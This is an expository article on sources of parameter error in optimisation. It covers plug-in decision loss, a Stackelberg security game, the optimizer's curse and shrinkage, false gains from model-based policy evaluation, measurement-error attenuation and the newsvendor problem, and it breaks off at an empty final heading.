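# Sources of parameter error in optimisation: environmental noise, limited knowledge and manipulated utilities

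## Estimated parameters and the cost of getting them wrong

Optimisation means choosing the best available decision, such as a shop's order quantity, a delivery firm's route or an investor's mix of assets. A mathematical function ranks the options by cost or utility. That function nearly always contains quantities that the decision maker cannot observe directly at the time, such as next month's demand, the travel time on each road or an opponent's payoffs. Operations researchers and game theorists call these quantities parameters and in practice replace them with estimates. Parameter error is the gap between the estimate and the actual value. Statisticians have long worked to reduce this gap, while decision theorists ask how much worse off it leaves the decision maker.

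Write x for the decision, θ for the true parameter, and u(x; θ) for the utility that x yields when the parameter is θ. The decision maker wants x(θ), the decision that maximises u(x; θ), but has only an estimate θ̂. The commonest response is to treat θ̂ as exact and choose x(θ̂), the *plug-in decision*. The term follows Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, who study doctors and other planners acting as if an estimated probability were accurate. The *decision loss*, also called regret, is then

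L(θ̂, θ) = u(x(θ); θ) − u(x(θ̂); θ).

Both terms use the true parameter, and the estimate affects the loss only through the decision it leads to. The loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever the plug-in decision is optimal under the true parameter. The utility that the decision maker expected beforehand does not enter the formula. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) uses costs instead of utilities, so its loss is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the lowest true cost available. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses the same definition.

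### Large errors that cost nothing

A more accurate estimate often doesn't lead to a better decision, although a perfect estimate gives zero loss. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that train predictions on the quality of the resulting decisions, gives a small example. Two items are worth 2.5 and 3, and there is room for only one, so the right choice is the second. The table lists four wrong estimates from that example, plus a fifth, in the last row, that is much closer to the true values.

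| Estimated values | Total squared error | Item chosen | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | second | 0 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 4 | 2 | second | 0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | second | 0 |
| 2.8 and 2.7 | 0.18 | first | 0.5 |

The top two rows have the same squared error but different losses. The estimate of 0.5 and 3 is by far the least accurate of the five, but it causes no loss because it undervalues an item that would be left behind anyway. The last estimate is nearly right but causes a loss of half a unit.

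Elmachtoub and Grigas note that when the objective is linear in the costs, doubling every estimated cost leaves the plug-in decision unchanged, so an estimator can be wrong by a factor of two everywhere without making the decision worse. They also show that fitting a model only for accuracy can lead to bad decisions. In their illustration, a traveller chooses between two roads whose costs depend on one observable feature, and must predict each cost with a straight line although the true relation is curved. Least-squares lines follow the 20 data points closely but cross at the wrong value of the feature, so the traveller picks the wrong road over a range of values. With lines chosen to minimise decision loss, the traveller picks the right road in all 20 cases, even though the lines fit the data very poorly.

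In medicine, a small error in a patient's estimated risk can change the recommended treatment, because recommendations often depend on a threshold. Dominitz and Manski cite a guideline of the American Society of Clinical Oncology that recommends considering preventive medication when a woman's predicted five-year probability of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. Predicting 0.30 when her true risk is 0.10 doesn't change the recommendation, but predicting 0.017 when it is 0.016 does. If the threshold is well chosen, though, the two options are almost equally good for a patient that close to it, so the change does little harm.

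In general, if putting θ̂ in place of θ changes the utility of every decision by at most ε, the plug-in decision loses at most 2ε. This is because the estimate understates the utility of the best decision by at most ε and overstates the utility of the chosen one by at most ε. In the last row of the table, each value is off by 0.3, so the loss can be at most 0.6, and the actual loss is 0.5. The loss can be far smaller when the decision varies on a continuous scale and the utility is smooth. With u(x; θ) = −(x − θ)², for example, the loss is the square of the error in θ, so an error of 0.1 leads to a loss of 0.01.

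*Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), a review, credits Elmachtoub and Grigas with showing that small prediction errors can cause large decision errors. A small error can flip the decision, but given the 2ε cap, small errors cause a large loss only if many of them add up within one decision, as along a route with hundreds of road segments, or if the utility itself jumps when the parameter changes slightly. Such jumps arise naturally when another person reacts to the decision, as in the security game below.

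### Where the error comes from

Parameter error has three main sources. The environment may be random, so that both a finite set of observations and the next outcome differ from the long-run pattern. The decision maker may not know enough about the process, for example because data are scarce or the assumed model has the wrong form. Finally, someone who gains from the decision may distort the evidence on purpose, which is called *manipulation*.

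*Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the model were fully known, and *epistemic* uncertainty is the part that better information could remove. Real problems mix the two. In *Uncertainty Injection*, Cui and Yu (2023) consider a base station that must divide its transmission power among several users. It needs the strength of each radio channel, which engineers estimate from short test signals called pilots. The error depends on background noise and on the length of the pilot, with longer pilots giving better estimates. The channels also fade at random, which no pilot can prevent. The labels can also be awkward to apply. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) notes that plugging in a naive estimate from a finite dataset is generally suboptimal and classes the cause as epistemic, although chance made the sample unrepresentative.

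It helps to see where along the way from the world to the decision each error gets in. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, a paper on protecting decisions against bad data and changed conditions together, lay out the path as a chain:

clean distribution → *contamination* → training distribution → *sampling* → finite sample → *shift* → conditions of use

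A shop might estimate demand from its sales records. The clean distribution describes how customers actually buy. Faulty tills, or an employee who enters false sales, make the distribution that generates the records differ from the clean one. The shop has only a year of records, a finite sample. By the time the new stock arrives, a competitor may have opened next door, so the shop may be selling under different conditions from those in which it collected the data. Li and colleagues call the errors from these three steps data contamination, statistical error and distributional shift, respectively.

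Their chain follows *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes the sources of error mainly by timing. Contamination happens before the decision, while statistical error and shift cause harm afterwards, when the decision is applied to data it was not fitted to.

The arrows do not correspond one to one to the three sources. Blanchet and colleagues put unintentional measurement error under contamination, along with outliers of any origin, and put malicious actors under shift, since an opponent can change the data a model receives once it is in use. Li and colleagues, however, allow an adversary at the contamination stage who inspects the clean sample and replaces a fraction of it. Manipulation can therefore enter at either stage, and an error's location does not show whether anyone intended it. Environmental noise enters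 at sampling and again in what happens after the decision. Limited knowledge has no arrow of its own. It enters when the decision maker uses a model to turn the sample into θ̂, and a model of the wrong form can give a wrong θ̂ even from a clean and very large sample.

### A guard and two targets

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses a game that is small enough to solve by hand and in which θ can be a single number. It is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and then responds. Models of this kind are used to schedule security staff at Los Angeles airport and in the US Federal Air Marshal Service.

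A defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. She loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A, 1 from a success at B, and 0 if the guard is at the target he attacks. The defender commits to guarding A with probability p and guards B the rest of the time. She could also leave both targets unguarded, but that never helps her in this example. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but he doesn't know where the guard will be on the day he attacks.

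If the defender splits the guard's time evenly, the attacker expects 3/2 from A and 1/2 from B, so he attacks A and she loses 1/2 on average. She can do better by increasing p, the probability that the guard is at A, because his attack becomes more likely to fail as long as he still prefers A. He expects 3(1 − p) from A and p from B, which are equal at p = 3/4. Beyond that point he switches to B, where the guard spends less than a quarter of the time, and she loses more than 3/4 on average. The best coverage is therefore (3/4, 1/4), which is worth −1/4 to her. This solution follows the *indifference rule*, which is to shift protection until the attacker has no reason to prefer either target and coverage cannot be improved further. Gan and colleagues note that the rule does not solve every game of this type.

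The defender's payoff of −1/4 depends on the attacker choosing A when he is indifferent between the targets, as he is at exactly (3/4, 1/4). If he attacked B, she would get −3/4. The solution is called a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* if the attacker is assumed to break ties in the defender's favour, and a *weak* one if he is assumed to break them against her.

When an estimate leaves several decisions tied, Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the one with the highest true cost is taken. The opposite assumption, that an opponent breaks ties favourably, is usually defended in security games on the grounds that the defender can induce the response she wants by giving up a little coverage. At (0.74, 0.26), the attacker expects 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, so he strictly prefers A and the defender gets −0.26. She can get as close to −1/4 as she likes this way. Under pessimistic tie-breaking,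 however, she has no best strategy, because her payoff improves as her coverage of A approaches 3/4 but drops sharply when it reaches 3/4. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that in a wider class of games, too, an optimistic equilibrium always exists but a pessimistic one may not.

The defence has limits. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) questions whether a small adjustment always brings about the favourable response, and warns that when it does not, the recommended strategy may not be the best one. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) objects that a follower who always finds his exact best response is an idealisation, and allows him a small error. At (3/4, 1/4) the follower is indifferent between the targets, so any error can send him to B. In the two-target game the adjustment works, but it relies on the defender knowing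 that the gain at A is 3.

If she misjudges the attacker's gain as g, she applies the indifference rule by solving g(1 − p) = p, which gives p = g/(1 + g). The attacker still acts on his real gain of 3.

| Estimated gain at A | Coverage of A and B | Attacker's true expected gain at A and B | Target attacked | Defender's utility | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 2/3 | A | −1/3 | 1/12 |
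| 3 (correct) | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 3/4 | A, by the tie rule | −1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4/5, 1/5 | 3/5, 4/5 | B | −4/5 | 11/20 |

Both estimates are off by 1, but the overestimate causes a loss 6.6 times as large. With the underestimate, A is guarded slightly too little, and the attacker still chooses A, the better-guarded target. With the overestimate, A is guarded too much, so the attacker switches to B, which is then protected only a fifth of the time. The attacker strictly prefers one target in both cases, so neither result depends on how ties are broken.

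The size of the overestimate hardly matters. For any g above 3, the loss is g/(1 + g) − 1/4, which starts at 1/2 just above the true value and stays below 3/4. An estimate of 3.01 gives a loss of about 0.5, while an estimate of 2.99 gives a loss of less than 0.001. For g below 3, the loss is 1/(1 + g) − 1/4, which doesn't reach 1/2 until the estimate falls to 1/3. The 2ε cap doesn't keep the loss small here, because ε measures the change in utility, not the change in the parameter. A tiny change in the attacker's gain can move his attack from one target to the other, which makes the defender's utility jump.

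An estimate can therefore be right on average and still be a poor basis for a decision. Suppose noise makes the defender's intelligence service report 2 half the time and 4 half the time. The reports average to the true value of 3, and her mean loss from acting on them is 19/60, or about 0.32. If she subtracts slightly more than 1 from every report, her estimates become too low on average, but her mean loss falls to just over 1/8. The same correction would make things worse against an attacker who had already feigned a lower gain at A.

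## Why picking the best-looking option magnifies error

The defender's intelligence reports were right on average, yet acting on them still led to some loss. A decision maker who compares several options has a further problem. Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option she chooses is too high on average, because an option is more likely to come out on top when its estimate errs upwards. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is closely related to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. Writers on experiments and data-driven decisions now use either name.

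Let option i have true value θᵢ and estimate θ̂ᵢ. For Smith and Winkler, the true value is what an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would find, while the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study. Assume that the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that θ̂ᵢ would average θᵢ over many repetitions of the study. The plug-in decision, c, is the option with the highest estimate, and b is the option with the highest true value. The *disappointment* is the estimated value of c minus its true value, θ̂_c − θ_c.

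The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the mean of the function is at least the function of the mean. Taking a maximum is convex, so

E[max(θ̂₁, …, θ̂ₙ)] ≥ max(E[θ̂₁], …, E[θ̂ₙ]) = max(θ₁, …, θₙ) = θ_b.

The left-hand side is the average estimate of the chosen option, and θ_b is at least as large as θ_c, so the average disappointment cannot be negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reaches the same result without Jensen's inequality. In every repetition, θ̂_c is at least θ̂_b because c has the highest estimate. The average of θ̂_b is θ_b, which is at least θ_c. Neither argument requires the errors to be normal or independent. The average disappointment is zero only if no other option's estimate ever exceeds that of the truly best option.

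### The size of the disappointment

Suppose all options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With two options, the higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average is unbiased, so the expected disappointment (the chosen option's estimate minus its true value) is half the expected distance. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2 and a mean absolute size of 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the expected disappointment is about 0.56.

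Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. If the estimates of ten equally good projects have a standard error of 10 million dollars, the winning estimate will therefore be about 15.4 million dollars too high on average. Each additional option adds less than the one before, and the expected disappointment for a hundred options is about 2.5 standard deviations.

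The effect weakens as the true values move apart, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. A programming error made the effect fade too quickly in the published figures, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. It falls to 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.

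The bias from picking the best-looking option is also weaker when the options share errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing the same oil field all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. Suppose two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is half a unit too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the bias disappears. If they always have opposite signs, the chosen option's estimate is a full unit too high every time.

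### A disappointing choice may still be the right one

When all the options are equally good, the decision maker is disappointed but has lost nothing, since no other choice would have been better. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate disappointment from loss in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on choosing between treatments after a randomised experiment. Their *selective* winner's curse is the disappointment, θ̂_c − θ_c, and their *global* winner's curse is the winning estimate minus the best true value, θ̂_c − θ_b. The selective curse minus the global curse is the decision loss, θ_b − θ_c.

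For two options with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, all three averages follow from the normal distribution:

| True gap between the options | Chance of choosing the worse one | Disappointment (selective) | Winning estimate minus best true value (global) | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none is worse | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
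| 3 | 2% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equal, but the decision loss is greatest when the gap between them is about one standard deviation. At that gap, mistakes are still common and are large enough to matter.

Correcting the winner's estimate does not necessarily reduce the decision loss. If an analyst subtracts 0.44 from both estimates in the second row, the winner's estimate becomes accurate on average, but the decision maker still chooses the same option. Some corrections make the choice worse. If the decision maker uses half the data to choose an option and the other half to estimate its value, the bias disappears because the second half did not affect the choice. But the estimates used to choose now rely on half as much data, so their errors are √2 times as large. At a true gap of 1, the chance of choosing the worse option rises from 24% to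 31%, and the average decision loss rises from 0.24 to 0.31.

Berman and colleagues found the same conflict in simulated experiments with two treatments. They recommend the plug-in choice for minimising decision loss, whatever the size of the true difference. To predict the winner's performance, they recommend *cross-fitting*, which repeats the split with the halves exchanged, when the treatments are equal or differ only slightly. When they differ by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate is also the best predictor, because the better treatment nearly always wins.

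Bias corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable. If a new web page wins a test against a firm's current one, the firm needs to know whether it won by enough to justify switching. Berman and colleagues warn that a correction can add so much variance that the firm can no longer tell.

### Shrinking the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy acts before the choice. They treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the decision maker would have expected without the study. Suppose that the true values of such options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the *prior*. Suppose also that estimate i has a normal error with standard deviation sᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value given the estimate is

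m + wᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − m), where wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + sᵢ²).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards m and pulls the unreliable ones furthest. The decision maker then chooses the option with the highest shrunken value.

For instance, a firm's past projects were worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The firm now has two proposals.

| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight w | Shrunken value |
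|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| B | 14 | 1 | 0.8 | 13.2 |

B is the better choice, even though A has the higher estimate. A project worth 16 million would be very unusual for this firm, and a study as rough as A's could easily produce that figure for an ordinary project. When every estimate is equally reliable and the options share one prior, shrinkage cannot change the ranking, so it removes the expected disappointment but does not reduce the decision loss.

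Shrinkage works because each option's shrunken value is its expected true value given the data, and this includes whichever option the data lead the decision maker to choose. The guarantee holds on average over many options drawn from the prior. If ten projects all happened to be worth 10 million, the highest shrunken value would still be too high on average, though by less than the highest raw estimate.

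It also depends on having the right prior and the right error model, and Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get them. In the example, the ranking depends on the standard deviation of past projects. If it were above about 5.4 million instead of 2 million, A would stay ahead. A would also lead, by 11.2 to 10.8, if B's study were as rough as A's. The error model also doesn't allow for a sponsor who inflates one estimate on purpose.

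One partial answer is to estimate the prior from a collection of similar options, an approach called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea, Smith and Winkler's paper and an article published a year later both used it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies it to collections of experiments and gives each experiment its own scale factor, so the amount of shrinkage can vary. The analyst must still decide which past cases are similar enough to share a prior, and a firm entering a new line of business may have none.

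### Correcting the promise when the decision is a number

Many decisions have too many options to list. A shop can order any quantity, and an investor can divide money among assets in endless ways. The curse applies to these decisions too. A decision fitted to past data looks better on those data than it will in use.

Suppose a shop chooses a stock level x before it knows demand ξ, and its cost is (x − ξ)². Demand has variance σ², and the shop has n past observations. The sample mean is the stock level with the lowest average cost on the past data. That average cost is σ²(1 − 1/n) in expectation, but the expected cost of the same stock level on a new day is σ²(1 + 1/n). With a variance of 100 and ten observations, the shop would on average estimate a cost of 90 from its records and then pay 110. The best possible stock level has an expected cost of 100, so half the gap of 20 is decision loss,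 and the other half arises because the lowest average cost on the past data underestimates the best achievable cost.

In this example, an analyst can estimate σ² and add 2σ²/n to the recorded cost. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) extends this kind of correction to a wide class of problems. Its criterion generalises Akaike's information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models by penalising each one for the number of parameters it fits. Iyengar and colleagues calculate how much each observation moves the fitted parameters and how much that movement changes the cost of the resulting decision. This gives a formula for the leading part of the bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they remove that part from the recorded performance.

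The usual alternative is cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly fits the decision on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the data are split into five parts, each decision is fitted on only 80% of them, so the test makes the final decision look somewhat worse than it is. Leaving out one observation at a time nearly removes this bias but requires solving an extra optimisation problem for each observation. The Optimizer's Information Criterion needs only the original solution, but the analyst must know the cost function and the decision rule well enough to derive the correction.

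A better estimate of performance can also lead to a better decision if the decision maker uses it to choose between rules. Iyengar and colleagues tested this on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations of their returns. They guarded against optimism by choosing each candidate portfolio to perform best under the worst return distribution within some distance of the data. Recorded performance cannot be used to set that distance because it always favours zero, which gives the portfolio fitted most closely to the data. Five-part cross-validation underestimated performance, but the corrected estimate followed true performance closely enough to identify the best distance.

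### Accurate models that promise illusory gains

The shop could work out what any stock level would have cost on each past day. A doctor's records show how a patient did on the treatment she received, but not how she would have done on another. Analysts often fill this gap with a predictive model, which they use first to find the best policy and then to predict that policy's gains. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. They show that it can predict large gains that do not exist, even when the data contain no noise.

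In their one-dimensional example, a treatment can take any level t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data, spread evenly over all levels, and fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99 with an outcome of 100, the fitted line has a slope of 99.5 and a root-mean-square error of about 6 points, nearly all of it from the top 1% of treatment levels. Since the line rises all the way, the analyst chooses t = 1 and expects an outcome of 99.5, but the real outcome is 0. Choosing levels at random would have given 50 on average.

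The cause is misspecification, because no straight line can follow the drop at the end. More data would not help, since the analyst already has an unlimited amount, and neither would splitting the sample, since both halves give the same line. The drop affects so few observations that it barely changes the overall accuracy, but the line's highest prediction is located there. That prediction, 99.5, is almost exactly the best outcome available, so the global winner's curse is close to zero even though the decision loss is 100.

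Bastani and colleagues concede that outcomes rarely collapse so abruptly in practice. But they argue that realistic problems, with many treatments and patient characteristics, have far more cases with little data, where a model can be wrong.

The second example shows that a model of the right form can also fail. Refugees go to one of two towns, and their outcomes depend on a personal score x, with mean 0, not on the town. Nearly all past refugees went to town B, so there is little evidence on whether x matters equally in both towns. In such cases analysts commonly use *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients small. Here the penalty makes the model treat half the effect of x as general and half as specific to B. The model is accurate for B, but it predicts only half the true effect of x in town A. People with negative scores therefore appear to do better in A, and the analyst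 sends them there. If the true outcome is x itself, the predicted average gain is about 0.2 and the true gain is zero. Separate samples give the same split and the same false gain. With enough refugees in town A the error would disappear, but in this example placements in A become rarer as the dataset grows.

Bastani and colleagues looked for this practice in papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. A keyword search found 875 articles, which a language model narrowed to 111 by screening the abstracts. The researchers read those 111 and kept the 55 that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. Of the 55, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used the same fitted model both to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Twenty-five papers defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, which the straight-line example shows is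 not enough.

Researchers simulated the placement of refugees in 43 locations in the United States to see how large the false gains might be in a realistic case. They matched the refugees' characteristics and the locations' sizes to a 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues, which proposed an algorithm for the task. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal component and a location component. Every location fills up under any assignment, so moving people around cannot change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others, and repeated the assignment 250 times with new groups. With the 2018 study's method, the predicted gain in employment was around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee placement range from 22% to 75%.

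The other two types of model they tried, a penalised regression and a set of random forests, predicted smaller gains that were equally false. They then re-evaluated the assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the data, as an earlier refugee study had done. The false gain did not shrink for the penalised regression and remained large for the 2018 method. It nearly vanished for the random forests, but those models produced sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation.

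Analysts can check a new policy without bias if past assignments were random with known probabilities. They look only at refugees whom the new policy would send where they actually went, and give more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. However, few refugees match. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would count, and in the simulation the estimates were too noisy to distinguish a 60% gain from none. Bastani and colleagues consider medium-sized datasets like this the most dangerous, because they are large enough to produce a convincing model but too small to show whether it is wrong.

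The simulation shows that the method would have reported gains of that size even if there were none. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the published gains are false. They add that Bansak's team, after seeing the criticism, produced new estimates that do not use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, and that these support a real gain.

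## Error from randomness in the environment

In the straight-line example, more data could not help because the model had the wrong shape. When chance causes the error, the value of more data depends on where the randomness occurs. For example, a florist buys bouquets every morning and throws away any left in the evening. Daily demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and is independent from day to day.

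Tomorrow's demand is random even if she knows this distribution exactly. Under this model, no forecast can have an error with a standard deviation below 20, so that much of her uncertainty is aleatoric.

If she doesn't know the mean, she has to estimate it from past days, and those days are a random sample. The average of n days has a standard error of 20/√n, which is 4 bouquets after 25 days, 2 after 100 and 1 after 400. Halving the sampling error takes four times as much data. But sampling error soon adds little to the error in forecasting a single day. With 25 days of records, the standard deviation of her forecast error is √(20² + 4²), or about 20.4 bouquets, so knowing the mean exactly would reduce it by only 0.4.

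Her records may also be inaccurate. Suppose her note of each day's demand is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 15. As she records more days, the average of her notes still approaches 100, but their standard deviation approaches √(20² + 15²) = 25 rather than 20, so she will keep overestimating how much demand varies. Measurement noise that averages zero can therefore permanently bias one estimate without biasing another made from the same data.

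### How noise flattens a slope

The best-known bias of this kind affects regression, where an analyst fits a line to see how one quantity changes with another. A farmer wants to know how much fertiliser adds to the value of his crop. He gives half his plots 40 kg per hectare and the other half 60 kg, and each kilogram really adds $3. At both doses, his scale reads 5 kg too high half the time and 5 kg too low the other half.

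| True dose (kg) | Recorded dose (kg) | Added value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | $120 |
| 40 | 45 | $120 |
| 60 | 55 | $180 |
| 60 | 65 | $180 |

The least-squares slope is the covariance of recorded dose and value divided by the variance of recorded dose. The recorded doses differ from their mean of 50 by −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the values differ from their mean by −30, −30, 30 and 30. The products of these paired differences add up to 1,200 and the squared dose differences to 500, so the slope is $2.40 per kilogram instead of $3. The scale's errors spread out the recorded doses without changing the harvests, which makes the line flatter.

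In general, let the outcome be y = βz + η, where z is the true predictor and η is unrelated noise. The analyst sees v = z + e, where the measurement error e is unrelated to both z and η. Then Cov(v, y) = β Var(z), because the errors contribute nothing to the covariance, while Var(v) = Var(z) + Var(e). With unlimited data, the fitted slope is

β × Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(e)).

Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Here the variances are 100 and 25, so the slope shrinks by a factor of 100/125, or 0.8. If fertiliser costs $2.50 per kilogram, the farmer gains 50 cents on each kilogram and should use it. His estimate shows a loss of 10 cents, so he stops. He would make the same mistake with data from a million plots if he measured them on the same scale.

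Errors in weighing the harvest would do less harm. If they were unrelated to the dose and to the scale's errors, they would scatter the points up and down, and more plots would average them out. Related errors in the two quantities can push the slope either way. For example, if the farmer has the area of a plot wrong, he misstates the dose and the harvest per hectare in the same direction, which can make the slope too steep. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), most of the literature deals with errors in only one of the two, and researchers often ignore measurement error even in simple cases with well-established corrections.

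The farmer can undo the attenuation if he knows the variance of the scale's errors. He subtracts that variance, 25, from the sum of squares for each of the four plots, and 1,200/(500 − 100) gives the correct slope of 3. To find the variance, he could weigh each dose twice and halve the variance of the difference between the readings, provided the two errors are independent. Such corrections generally need either repeat measurements or a smaller set of accurate ones.

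*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies the same subtraction in a simulation built from HeartSteps, a 42-day study of an app that chose up to five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. The simulated error affects only one predictor, the accumulated burden of earlier suggestions. Noise can also bias a computed decision directly. *Learning Minimum-Energy Controls from Heterogeneous Data* (2020) uses records of past runs to calculate the inputs that steer a system to a target with the least energy. If the records are noisy, the calculated inputs are typically wrong even with unlimited data, but subtracting terms that depend on the noise variance makes them converge to the correct values as the data grow.

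The flatter slope is sometimes the right one to use. A grain buyer who sees only a reading from this scale and wants to predict the harvest should use $2.40, because an extreme reading is partly error. Smith and Winkler's weight for shrinking an unreliable estimate has the same form as the factor of 0.8, for the same reason. The farmer, however, needs $3 because he is choosing the dose itself.

### Why average demand is usually the wrong order

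Suppose now that the florist knows the distribution of demand exactly. Each bouquet sells for $10, and she must decide how many to buy. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller whose papers are worthless the next day. Average demand is 100 bouquets, but that may not be the best number to order.

One more bouquet costs her c dollars and brings in $10 only if demand is high enough to sell it. She should therefore keep adding bouquets until the probability that demand exceeds her order falls to c/10. This means she should run out on 10% of days if a bouquet costs $1 and on 90% if it costs $9.

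| Cost per bouquet | Best order | Average daily profit | Average daily profit from ordering 100 | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 126 | $865 | $820 | $45 |
| $5 | 100 | $420 | $420 | $0 |
| $9 | 74 | $65 | $20 | $45 |

Ordering the average demand is best only when a bouquet costs exactly half its selling price. At a cost of $9, it gives up more than two-thirds of the available profit. Her estimates are correct, but she treats random demand as if it always equalled its mean, even though ordering one bouquet too many costs a different amount from ordering one too few. The mean was the best order for the shop in the previous section because its cost was the squared difference between stock and demand, so equal errors in either direction cost the same.

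Treating demand as fixed also gives the wrong profit forecast. At a cost of $1 per bouquet, an order of 100 would earn $900 if demand were always 100. But she throws bouquets away on slow days and cannot make up for it on busy ones, when she has only 100 to sell, so her average sales are 92.

Small errors in her estimates matter much less. If she relies on her hurried notes and thinks the standard deviation is 25, she orders 132 bouquets instead of 126 and loses about $1.60 a day. If she knows the standard deviation but estimates the mean from 25 days of accurate records, she loses an average of about 70 cents a day, and with 100 days she loses about 18 cents. Near the best order, profit changes so gradually that halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

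### Optimising over the whole distribution

*Stochastic programming* generalises the florist's calculation. The decision maker chooses x to maximise the expected value of u(x; ξ), where ξ is random with a specified distribution, instead of replacing ξ with its mean.

Many such problems have two stages, because the decision maker can react once she sees what happens. Suppose bouquets cost $5 in the morning, but the florist can have more delivered during the day for $8 each. Each bouquet bought in the morning saves her $8 if she needs it, so she should buy until the probability of needing one more falls to 5/8. The option of later deliveries reduces her best morning order from 100 to about 94 and raises her average profit from $420 to $439. A model that ignored this option would lead her to order too many in the morning.

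The number of possible futures grows very quickly with the number of random quantities. Twenty quantities that can each be low, medium or high have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. The usual way to avoid evaluating them all is *sample average approximation*, which draws a manageable number of outcomes from past records or a simulation and chooses the decision with the best average result across them. With 100 days of accurate records and bouquets at $1 each, the florist would order enough to meet the 90th-lowest demand on record.

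This method does not assume that demand is normal, but it uses the data less efficiently if demand is normal. By the standard large-sample formulas, her order would have a standard error of about 3.4 bouquets, compared with about 2.7 if she assumed normal demand and estimated its mean and standard deviation.

The best average result across a sample is also too optimistic, as it was for the shop in the previous section. In the numerical experiments of *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), this bias often shrank slowly as the sample grew and could still be significant in large samples.

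*Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) points out another weakness of plain sample averaging, which is that it gives the same decision in every situation, even when holidays or promotions would help predict demand. Suppose the florist's demand averages 112 on sunny days and 88 on rainy ones, with each kind of day equally common. Once she knows the weather, the standard deviation of demand falls from 20 to 16, so part of what looked like chance came from missing information.

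However, she then has fewer relevant records. If she splits 100 days into two equal groups by weather, the standard error of each group's average is 16/√50, or about 2.3, compared with 2 for the overall average. With many features, few past days closely resemble tomorrow. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) notes that methods that weight past cases by similarity, without assuming a particular formula, typically converge more slowly than methods that ignore the features.

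### Limiting the bad outcomes

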